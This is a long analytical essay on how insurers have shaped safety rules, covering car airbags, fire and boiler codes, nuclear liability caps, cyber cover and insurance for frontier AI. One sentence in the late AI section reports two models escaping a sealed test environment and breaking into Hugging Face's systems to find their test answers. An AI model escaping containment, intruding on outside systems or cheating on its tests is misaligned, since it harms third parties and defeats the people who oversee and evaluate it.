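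Eaton, Yale and Towne, a large maker of car parts, also helped at the beginning. It developed an airbag with Ford and demonstrated it to NHTSA in 1968. Its shares reached a record high in August 1969 as investors expected a rule. But its customers were carmakers, and by June 1970 it was telling NHTSA that, although it supported the aim, the industry could not meet the deadline. Insurers did not depend on carmakers in this way. Even so, Nader has complained that many insurance executives avoid upsetting industries that might be their customers.

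Consumer advocates won the 1966 law, and Nader and the Center for Auto Safety, which he helped start, kept pressing for airbags. In 1971 they criticized the delay and sued to make Volpe disclose his dealings with the White House, but lost. They might have sued over the 1981 withdrawal if State Farm had not, and public health groups were ready to take part. But State Farm had more money, and a judge could hardly dismiss the country's largest car insurer as an opponent of business.

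Buyers' demand is the main alternative to these political explanations, but the early evidence for it is weak. Ford advertised safety heavily in 1956, sold fewer cars than Chevrolet and dropped the campaign, and many in the industry concluded that safety does not sell. Surveys gave conflicting results. In one by Chrysler, 84% of couples preferred seat belts to airbags, but Chrysler had given them a long list of the airbag's disadvantages. GM found that about half of its respondents preferred airbags, and did not publish the result for years. Demand became strong in the late 1980s, and Albaum credits it with airbags prevailing over automatic belts. He adds that airbags spread in Canada, Australia and Europe because customers there had heard about the American experience. That experience came from cars built under the federal rule, so demand helps explain why carmakers chose airbags over automatic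 belts, but not why they had to install one or the other.

The insurers' largest contribution was therefore State Farm's lawsuit, which revived the rule after regulators rescinded it in 1981. Insurers had not invented the airbag or proposed the rule, and for most of the 1970s Allstate did much more than the others. State Farm's lawsuit fits Olson's theory that a very large member of a group may act alone, since the company could expect a large share of any savings.

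Some of the carmakers' objections were sound. In 1969 GM reported that an inflating airbag had thrown back a dummy of a six-year-old with lethal force. Engineers reduced the danger but did not remove it, and in the 1990s passenger airbags killed children and small adults. Carmakers and insurers then worked together to promote seat belts, move children to the back seat and design gentler airbags. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives between 1987 and 2017, including about 2,800 in 2017. In 1977 it had forecast that passive restraints in general would save 12,000 lives a year. The number saved by airbags is much lower, partly because most people now wear seat belts.

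### A permanent lobby

In 1988 California voters approved a law regulating insurance prices, after a bitter campaign between insurers and consumer advocates. According to *Insurers Can Be Sentinels for Health and Safety* (Nader, 2023), some insurance executives wanted to repair their reputation and agreed to work with their former opponents on road safety. This led to the founding of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety in 1989. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that insurers hoped safer cars would slow the rise in premiums. The group sought to regulate drivers as well as carmakers, with aims that included compulsory safety features and a return to the 55-mile-per-hour speed limit.

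The board of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety has equal numbers of insurance and consumer members. The insurers provide the money, but both sides set the priorities, according to the group's *About Advocates*. This is a formal version of Yandle's alliance between people who profit from a rule and people who support it on principle. The alliance has lasted, and the group's *Roadmap to Safety* (2025) names an executive of the insurer NJM and a police chief as co-chairs for 2026.

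*Tapping Into the Vast Safety Potential of “Loss Prevention”* (Nader 2024) gives the group's budget as only $2.2 million a year and an insurer's membership fee as about $200,000. State Farm, Allstate and Nationwide pay, but as of 2024 GEICO, one of the largest car insurers, did not. Nader had also listed Progressive as a non-member the year before. GEICO and Progressive benefit from safer cars whether or not they pay.

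The estimates of what Advocates has achieved come from the Pacific Institute for Research and Evaluation (PIRE), a research organisation, and Nader reports them as an admirer of the group:

| PIRE estimate | State laws Advocates helped to pass | Savings to society | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 report | 444 | $1.6 trillion since 1990 | Not given by Nader |
| Later study | 495 | $2 trillion | 215,000 |

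The 2020 report also credits Advocates with helping to stop the repeal of at least 66 laws, and estimates that insurers saved $773 billion in claims and processing costs. These figures probably overstate the group's own influence, because many others campaigned for the same laws, on matters such as seat belts, child seats and motorcycle helmets. But even if Advocates caused only a thousandth of the estimated savings, which come to about $26 billion a year over 30 years, it saved insurers $26 million a year, about ten times what it costs to run.

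Insurers spend little on lobbying even though it seems to pay so well, and competition is one likely reason. When crashes become less costly, every insurer's claims fall, but competition and price regulation then push premiums down too. An insurer may keep the savings only until it next cuts prices. Much of the benefit goes to drivers, which is good for the public but gives insurers less reason to pay for more lobbying.

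Insurers have spent more on research. Their contributions to IIHS and its data institute total $600 million, an average of about $9 million a year since 1959. In 1995 IIHS began to publish crash-test ratings, which encourage carmakers to improve their cars without any new law. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, who all work for IIHS, estimate in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (2026) that the ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. They compared actual deaths with the number expected if the share of cars rated "good" had stayed where it was when each test began. The estimate excludes the effect of airbags and some other features required by law, but it includes lives saved by improvements that carmakers might have made anyway.

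## Fire, boiler, nuclear and cyber insurers

Unlike car insurers, which had no contracts with carmakers, insurers of factories and power stations have alternatives to lobbying. They can make their own safety rules a condition of cover, ask the state to bear part of the loss, or stop selling the cover. Insurers have done all three, and each gives them less reason to campaign for a public safety law.

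### Private rules that became law

In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had protected the mill against fire. The insurer refused, so Allen and other mill owners founded a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders. It inspected members' mills and turned away careless owners, and mill owners elsewhere copied it. These "factory mutuals" returned unspent premiums to their members, so every fire they prevented saved the members money. They later pressed members to install automatic sprinklers. By 1895 sprinkler installers around Boston were following conflicting rules on pipe sizes, so engineers from the mutuals and other insurers met to agree on one set. Most American building codes now refer to the standard that grew out of those meetings.

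Steam boilers followed a similar path. In 1865 a boiler explosion on the Mississippi steamboat Sultana killed more than a thousand people. The next year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which sold cover together with regular inspections. It had no power over boilers it did not insure. Public rules came only after a boiler explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules in 1907. Boiler insurers helped to draft a national code, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a few years later and states then wrote into law.

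Fire insurers also paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Its founder, William Merrill, had come to Chicago to inspect the wiring of the 1893 World's Fair, and insurers there funded his testing of electrical products from 1894. Insurers, engineers and architects drew up a national electrical code in 1897, which cities adopted as law. Federal workplace rules now allow employers to use certain products only if a recognised laboratory, such as UL, has certified them.

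Fire insurers lobbied for building safety rules. An insurer could inspect a client's building but not the one next door, from which a fire could spread. In 1904 a fire in Baltimore destroyed more than 1,500 buildings. The insurers' trade body, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, published a model building code the following year and sent engineers to inspect cities. Six months before the earthquake and fire of 1906, the engineers warned San Francisco to expect a catastrophic fire. The board later graded cities on their fire protection, and the grades affected premiums, so property owners paid more if their council ignored the board's advice.

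American building rules still work in much the same way. The federal government barely regulates the construction of homes, and states and localities usually adopt some version of a model code, as the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue point out. Property insurers rate these codes and press localities to enforce them, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

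### Nuclear power and the liability cap

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors. Insurers had no record of reactor accidents and faced a possible loss larger than any they had covered. The owners wanted liability cover of $50 million or more, which no single insurer could provide. In 1956 insurers formed three pools to share the risk, and together they offered $60 million.

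The nuclear insurance pools took on their first client in March 1957, six months before Congress acted, so Trout's description of a total lack of cover in the industry's early days is slightly too strong. But insurers would not cover more than $60 million, and a serious accident could cost far more.

The insurers' clients pressed hardest for state protection. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says power companies and equipment makers told Congress that they would probably stay out of nuclear power unless it limited their liability. Their best argument was that insurers refused to cover the whole risk. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. Operators of large reactors had to buy all the private cover available, the government would pay the next $500 million, and total liability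 was capped at $560 million. If an accident had caused $2 billion of damage, victims could have recovered at most 28% of their losses unless Congress voted more money.

Congress later moved the government's share onto the industry. Under a 1975 amendment, each large reactor had to contribute up to $5 million if an accident at any of them cost more than private insurance would pay. Private cover had reached $160 million by 1979, so 80 reactors were enough to replace the federal money:

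$160 million + (80 × $5 million) = $560 million.

The NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in November 1982. The limit has since risen with the reactors' contributions, and by October 2020 it was $13.4 billion, of which insurers provided $450 million. It is still below some estimates of the worst case. Arceneaux and colleagues collected operators' estimates of the damage outside the plant in a very severe accident, which ranged from about $6 billion to $57 billion. They put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation if the damage from an accident exceeds the limit, but has not committed a sum. In 2024 it extended the Act to 2065.

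Insurers watched the plants closely even though their maximum loss was fixed. Their pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), employs nuclear engineers, inspects reactors and adds surcharges for plants that perform badly. Trout cites a 1981 study, which inferred from ANI's premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating one reactor. A government-commissioned estimate was once in 20,000 years. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth.

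In politics, though, nuclear insurers have spoken mainly about how to pay for accidents. In 2002 ANI testified to a Senate subcommittee on the Price-Anderson Act's financial requirements. ANI's witness said that the National Association of Independent Insurers, which had joined State Farm's lawsuit over airbags, also joined the statement (Quattrocchi 2002).

### After Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within their $160 million limit. The liability policy did not cover cleaning up the plant, which took 12 years and cost about $973 million. Other operators had reason to worry, because they could face a similar bill and a second accident anywhere might turn the public against every plant.

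In December 1979 nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to avoid heavier regulation. INPO sends teams of engineers, including staff on loan from other operators, to inspect plants. It grades each plant and shows the results to the chief executives of the other companies, but not to the public. In 1980 the operators also founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). It first covered the cost of replacement electricity during a long shutdown, and later also covered damage to the plant. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, so a company that left INPO would also lose its insurance.

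The arrangement worked slowly at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the plant closed only when the NRC, the public regulator, shut it in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO did have a great deal of leverage over the company's leaders. Early in 1988 it took its complaints to the owner's board, and the chairman and the president soon left.

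### Leaving the market

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $32.5 billion. Insurers and the reinsurers that insure them then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. The price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout.

Property owners needed terrorism cover to get loans, so they joined insurers in asking Congress for help. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 made insurers offer the cover again and committed the government to paying most of their losses above a threshold. Trout criticises the scheme because the government charges insurers only after an attack and at a flat rate, which does not reward them for choosing safer clients or encouraging precautions. Trout also cites evidence that the scheme creates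 more moral hazard (taking less care because someone else will pay for the loss) among insurers than similar schemes abroad.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and data theft. It grew after 2002, when California required companies to tell people about stolen personal data and the victims began to sue. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them.

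*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the cyber insurance market grew but insurers did little to improve security. Insurers rely on long questionnaires about a client's precautions. A company can truthfully answer that it requires a second proof of identity at login and still have old accounts that work without one. Because insurers cannot easily tell careful clients from careless ones, most set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays much the same as before. Past claims are also a poor guide to future losses, since hackers change their methods. Insurers did not foresee a surge in 2019 and 2020 in ransomware, in which hackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

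Brokers and clients want light checks, so an insurer that insists on closer inspection may lose business to competitors, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). The lawyers insurers provide after a breach sometimes prefer not to have a record of which safeguards were missing, because a plaintiff could use it in court. Keeping no record limits what the insurer has to pay, but also deprives it of the data it needs to prevent the next breach.

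Trout gives a more favourable account. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion, yet cyber insurers' losses that year were only 32.4% of their premiums. Trout blames the bad years of 2020 and 2021 on the pandemic. He also notes that insurers can demand precautions even when they cannot price each client's risk accurately. But the loss figures show only that insurers charged enough overall and excluded enough of the worst risks, not that clients became safer. Trout accepts that the figures show little about how well insurers price individual clients.

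Cyber insurers have also feared a single failure that hits thousands of clients at once, such as a flaw in Microsoft Windows. They have at times asked the government for a backstop, a promise to pay losses above some level. Without one, many exclude attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure and limit how much cover they sell. Schwarcz and Wolff think faith in insurers also delayed public rules. Congress did not pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

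### Do insurers reduce harm?

Legal scholars have argued for years over how well regulation by insurance works. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers often have better information than governments and can do more with it. An insurer collects data on every claim and loses money when it misjudges a danger, while officials are not paid for performance. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff list seven ways insurers regulate, among them pricing, research and "engagement with public regulators", which includes lobbying.

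Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (a co-author of the cyber insurance work) replied in 2022 that insurers' safety efforts mostly offset the extra risk that insurance itself creates. Suppose a town's uninsured factories have 10 fires a year. Once the owners buy insurance, they become careless and there are 14. The insurer then inspects the factories and the number falls to 11. The insurer can say it prevented three fires, but there is still one more than before anyone bought insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz also argue that an insurer has little reason to spend money on making a client safer, because a competitor can then offer that client a lower premium.

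*The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers' ransom payments finance more hacking, which raises demand for insurance. It suggests that insurers could even lobby to keep risks high. This is a theory about incentives, and the car insurers' campaign for airbags is a clear case against it.

The evidence in Trout is mixed on whether insurance reduces harm. One study found that car insurance raised road deaths through moral hazard. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, although they were safer than average to begin with. Insurance seems to do little about frequent, small-scale pollution, and may make it worse, but it has reduced leaks from underground storage tanks. Even sceptics accept that specialised insurers can be effective.

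Trout works for a company that insures AI, so has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research. Trout's test is whether the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard adds. There is most room for improvement where a rare accident would hurt outsiders, because customers will not punish the company in advance and managers tend to neglect unlikely disasters. Whether insurers use that room depends on four things:

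| | Insurers do more to reduce harm | Insurers do less |
|---|---|---|
| Client | A few large companies that keep good records | Many consumers or small firms |
| Risk | Very large losses that the insurer must cover, with clear liability | Small losses, crime, or harm that appears decades later, as with asbestos |
| Insurer | A mutual or a specialist | A general insurer, or a state fund that charges everyone the same |
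| Market | One insurer or a few | Many insurers that compete on price |

Liability rules affect whether insurers invest in safety, because an insurer can cut its payouts either by preventing accidents or by defending lawsuits better. If victims need not prove fault, legal defence achieves less and prevention becomes the better investment. A concentrated insurance market can also work against safety, because where a company is liable only for falling below normal industry practice, a dominant insurer may prefer that normal practice stay undemanding.

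The framework is mostly theoretical, and Trout does not estimate the size of these effects. It also implies that insurers could do most about catastrophes, but that these are the risks they most want to exclude. Trout concludes that the government will often have to require catastrophe cover, and applies this conclusion to frontier AI.

### Why some insurers seek rules and others a cap

An insurer can reduce harm without asking for a law, as the factory mutuals did for decades. It is more likely to want a law when the danger comes from people outside its contracts, such as carmakers or the owners of neighbouring buildings. It must also be unable to drop the risk cheaply. Regular claims make lobbying more likely too, because insurers can use them to estimate roughly how much a rule would save. Car and fire insurers met all of these conditions.

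Insurers tend to seek a cap or a backstop when one event could ruin them and they have too little experience to price it. Their clients usually want the same thing because they need the cover to do business. Nuclear and terrorism insurers had allies among the companies they insured. An insurer that asks for stricter rules may instead have to oppose its own clients.

A cap on insurers' payouts weakens their financial reason to support safety rules. If a new rule cut the chance of a major reactor accident from 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 200, and the accident would cost $50 billion, the rule would be worth $250 million a year to the public. Insurers, who would pay at most $450 million per accident, would save only $2.25 million a year, less than 1% of the benefit.

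Exclusions also weaken insurers' reason to lobby. Cyber insurers have good reason to want safer software from companies such as Microsoft, and their policies give them no control over those companies. But they can rewrite their terms every year, and excluding the worst risks is easier than fighting a software company in Congress. If the state made them cover those risks without a cap, they would have much the same reason to lobby as car insurers did, although they might first lobby against the requirement.

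## Insurers and frontier AI

Insurers have responded to AI mainly by seeking the right to exclude it from coverage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard wording that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional clauses that exclude generative AI. General liability policies pay when a business injures someone, damages property or harms a reputation. According to Verisk, the data company that owns ISO, the broadest clause excludes all of these harms if they arise out of generative AI, a narrower one excludes only "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, and another excludes injury and damage from a client's products or finished work (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

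According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), ISO's definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning model that can create content or responses, such as text or code. Every frontier model fits this definition. Some insurers went further, including W.R. Berkley, which proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff's complaint mentioned AI.

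The Berkley example comes from *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Allen counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG, that filed AI exclusions with state regulators. By April 2026 state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of the requests.

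An insurer that files an exclusion may never use it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Jergler that nobody may know how widely insurers use the clauses until policies come up for renewal. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September.

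Sources disagree about how much AI risk insurers already exclude. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Allen writes that today's general policies mostly cover AI, because insurers wrote them before generative AI spread. Both can be partly right, since a policy that does not mention AI may still exclude the kind of harm that AI causes.

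### Why insurers are wary

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association found that generative AI fails three of them and has trouble with five more. Allen's paper gives two different lists of the three failures, but both include the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about how a client uses AI.

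The largest possible loss is a problem for insurers because thousands of companies use the same few AI models. Insurance depends on most clients not having accidents at the same time, but one fault in a popular model could cause losses for many clients at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a large insurance broker, has said insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

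The size of a typical claim is also hard to guess. A chatbot's false statement cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Ordinary business clients have made few claims so far. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that deploy AI barely appear. Insurers' exclusions are therefore based more on fear of future losses than on past payouts.

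### What insurers will cover

A small specialist market has grown up alongside the exclusions. These are the main products that Allen describes:

| Insurer | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (since 2018) | An AI system that performs worse than promised | Insurer and client agree a target, such as an error rate, in advance |
| Armilla AI, backed by Lloyd's insurers | Poor performance, false output, breaches of regulation | Up to $25 million per client |
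| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | Up to $50 million per client, who must meet AIUC's safety standard and pass outside tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at medium and large companies that use it |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, infringement of rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies that develop or run their own generative models |

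AIUC's quarterly tests resemble the factory mutuals' inspections and could make individual products safer. But its $50 million coverage limit is a twentieth of the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophic event in California's SB 53.

Frontier developers cannot buy nearly enough cover. OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can pay (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic's insurance had not paid for all of its copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent.

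Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that insurers' refusal to cover AI could improve safety, because AI companies would need clearer safety standards to win customers back. Allen similarly writes that for most American businesses an activity that cannot be insured is effectively prohibited. This may be true of a hospital or a small software company, but OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to build larger models with little cover against a catastrophe. If insurers withdraw, cautious deployers may slow down while the developers with the most dangerous models carry on.

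### Why AI is different from cars

Car insurers had to keep paying for crashes, but a general liability insurer can exclude AI from a policy at the next renewal and keep selling the rest. The Institute for Law & AI points out that insurers benefit from any reduction in the risks they cover, but an insurer that excludes AI no longer gets that benefit when AI becomes safer.

An insurer that excludes AI loses some business, and the profit on that business is the most a safety rule could be worth to it. Suppose an insurer collects $1 billion a year in liability premiums, and its clients would pay 10% more for a policy that covered AI. If the insurer would keep a tenth of the extra $100 million as profit, excluding AI costs it $10 million a year. A $5 million lobbying campaign that raised the chance of a suitable rule by 5 percentage points would bring an expected gain of $500,000 a year, so it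 would take ten years to recover the cost.

The numbers are invented, and the exclusion would cost much more if clients moved their whole account to a competitor that covered AI.

### What could tie insurers to AI losses

Courts could surprise insurers, as they have before, by ruling that policies already sold cover AI losses. In the COVID-19 pandemic, many insurers believed they had excluded business interruption claims and then lost in court, according to Trout. In 2023, in a dispute over about $1.4 billion, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that insurers could not use an act-of-war exclusion to refuse the drugmaker Merck's claim for the NotPetya cyberattack. But in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims that its social media products were addictive.

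Even if insurers lost a series of coverage disputes, they would be exposed to AI losses only briefly. They can change the wording when a policy expires, and future safety rules would not affect losses on old policies. Insurers tend to respond by changing their policies, as they did with cyber risk. From 2020 the Lloyd's of London insurance market required its members to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, which led to some new exclusions.

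Client demand is a steadier influence on insurers. The Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who choose insurance for companies in six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about uninsurable AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market should develop, as one did for cyber risks.

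If Abraham and Sharkey are right, insurers will have a growing interest in reliable AI products. But insurers' clients mostly want protection against their own chatbots' mistakes, and have little reason to pay for cover against a disaster that would mainly hurt strangers.

A legal duty to insure would tie insurers most strongly to frontier AI. Massachusetts made car liability insurance compulsory in 1927, and every state except New Hampshire eventually followed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the insurance required for nuclear power. The Oxford paper *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* proposes compulsory cover for some uses of AI. It also recommends strict liability for some AI harms, so that victims need not prove fault, and larger punitive damages for catastrophes too big to insure.

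Some insurers may already be exposed to AI risks that they cannot easily exclude. Cyber insurers sell protection against hacking, and attackers increasingly use AI. An insurer that excluded every AI-assisted attack would soon have little cover left to sell. In the OpenAI incident of July 2026, two models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of the answers to their test. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time, so an insurer that paid for such a break-in would have no more leverage over OpenAI than car insurers had over carmakers.

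The danger to cyber insurers is growing quickly. The broker Gallagher Re estimates that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Criminals needed skilled staff to run a ransomware attack, so small businesses were not worth attacking. If AI replaces the staff, those businesses become targets.

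Life insurers are also exposed to catastrophic risk, because they pay for deaths from almost any cause. They already model pandemics, and came through COVID-19 fairly well, as Trout records. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could cost them a great deal, but the low probability of such an attack weakens their reason to lobby. If an attack that would cost life insurers $100 billion had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a rule that cut the chance by a fifth would save the sector an average of $20 million a year, shared among hundreds of companies.

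### A compulsory insurer for catastrophes

Trout, who works for AIUC, compares two ways of making AI insurance compulsory. Under the weaker one, a wide range of developers and deployers would have to carry about $100 million of cover for many kinds of harm. Trout expects insurers to compete for this business on price, make modest efforts to study the risk and learn more as claims come in. Companies such as Google and Microsoft would insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Insurers would exclude catastrophes unless the law forbade it.

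Trout prefers a mandate that applies only to the few developers at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. It would have four main features:

- Each developer must have at least about $2 billion of cover.
- The policy may not exclude attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or harm from the widespread use of AI agents.
- A captive that insures only its parent does not count.
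- The insurer must have a strong financial rating, so that it can resist pressure to charge too little.

Trout bars captive insurers because a premium paid to one stays inside the company, and because a captive has the same optimism and the same reasons to hurry as its owner. Trout also set the limit high because people in the industry said that policies above about $100 million receive far more of an insurer's attention.

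Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such cover. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. At 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or up to 4% of the $5 billion in revenue required for the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

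The government would therefore have to help create an insurer. It could encourage developers to form a mutual, which could borrow the developers' engineers. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurers into a joint underwriting association, a pool that shares risks the normal market refuses. Trout expects the mutual to charge less than the association and do more to prevent accidents. Either would be the only insurer of its kind, so it would keep the benefits of its own safety research.

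The mutual may well be the better choice for safety inside the companies, but it would be a poor counterweight to their lobbying because they would own it and be bound by the rules. A pool owned by insurers would be more independent and would have $2 billion at stake for each client. But if an accident caused $50 billion of damage, the pool would pay only 4%, so its interest in stricter rules would still be much smaller than the public's.

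Trout also considers the objection that compulsory insurance would strengthen a lobby against victims, because insurers that had to pay for AI accidents might campaign and litigate to keep developers' liability narrow. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people counterbalance insurers' lawyers in bar associations, and that courts in many places award more when they know a defendant is insured. Trout also cites a study of American laws that restricted injury claims in the 1970s and 1980s, which found little evidence that the insurance lobby had much influence on them.

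The first reply relies on a 1963 article, and none of the three shows that insurers would not try. The third reply also weakens the hope that insurers could be an effective counterweight to AI companies. If insurers had little influence over injury law, which directly affects their costs, they may have no more over frontier AI.

### Allen's four measures

Allen wants insurers to cover AI because cover would help businesses adopt it. Fathom paid for the research, and licensing the kind of verifier it promotes is one of the paper's four recommendations:

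| Measure | How it would work |
|---|---|
| An incident database | Companies report AI failures anonymously to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with some protection from penalties. Congress makes reporting compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure |
| A working group on exclusions | State and federal officials recommend how broad exclusions should be, map what businesses cannot insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each kind of policy covers AI |
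| A staged federal backstop | Insurers pay first, the AI industry pays the next layer and the government pays only above both. Congress prepares the scheme now but waits for better loss data |
| Licensed verifiers | Independent bodies check AI systems against agreed standards, which gives insurers a basis for pricing |

The database borrows from aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of near-miss reports each year because the reports are anonymous and give them some protection. The database has the widest support of the four. A July 2026 report with 37 authors, from AIUC, Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, also recommended it. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, want standardised reporting to be compulsory. Better data would help an insurer justify a campaign for safety rules.

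The July report outlines a backstop that follows the later form of the nuclear scheme. Private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, and an industry fund would cover tens of billions of dollars more. This is better than a government promise alone, because developers would have a reason to watch one another. But the $500 million cap would remove most of insurers' financial reason to press for stricter rules, as the cap did for nuclear insurers.

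Verifiers would help insurers by showing which clients are careful, and under some bills their approval would also make lawsuits against those clients harder to win. Ohio's House Bill 628 would have courts presume that a verified system's owner is not liable for the kind of harm the verifier checked. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that verifiers would need a state license and could not own shares in their clients.

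Most of the package concerns deployers, and Allen's case for it does not depend on a risk of catastrophe. Insurers could support all four measures without asking frontier developers to change how they train or test models.

### What insurers have asked of lawmakers

Much of the insurance industry's public activity on AI concerns its own use of the technology. Insurers use AI to set prices, handle claims and detect fraud. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state regulators, issued a bulletin on how it expected insurers to govern and test such systems, and more than half the states have adopted it. In 2025 the NAIC considered going further with a questionnaire for insurers and possibly a model law, but its members disagreed about what was needed, according to S&P Global (2025).

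Industry groups have tried to shape these rules. The American Insurtech Council, a trade group, drafted a model law, the *Artificial Intelligence for Insurers Compliance Act* (2025), which a committee of state legislators was due to discuss in November 2025. The draft promises fairness, accountability and transparency, but writing the first text gives the group a good chance of keeping stricter duties out. The Reinsurance Association of America's *Artificial Intelligence* presents AI as a way for insurers to improve their work, but one that carries legal risks from bias, loss of privacy and weak security.

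In December 2025, President Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws. *Insurers and states split over Trump AI preemption order* (Recamara, 2025) reported that insurance groups and state lawmakers disagreed about it. State regulators object to preemption, which would take power from them. *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation* (NAIC, 2026) defends state oversight of insurers' AI under the federal law that leaves insurance to the states. The NAIC speaks for the regulators, not the companies they supervise.

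Insurers want light rules on their own AI, but they could still support oversight of frontier AI, which would not apply to them. An insurer could consistently oppose a law on automated pricing and support audits of OpenAI.

Liability matters more to insurers. An insurer sets its price before it knows how courts will treat a claim, so it loses money if liability widens after it has sold the policy. American insurers backed many of the laws that limited injury claims in the 1970s and 1980s. But predictable liability also brings them customers. Aon has asked US lawmakers for a national framework with clear liability rules and "viable insurance markets" (Browne Jacobson, *Aon calls for national AI regulation framework*). In November 2026, when Anthropic called for mandatory checks on AI, the trade press suggested that the company's position on liability might matter most to insurers (Sellers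 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*).

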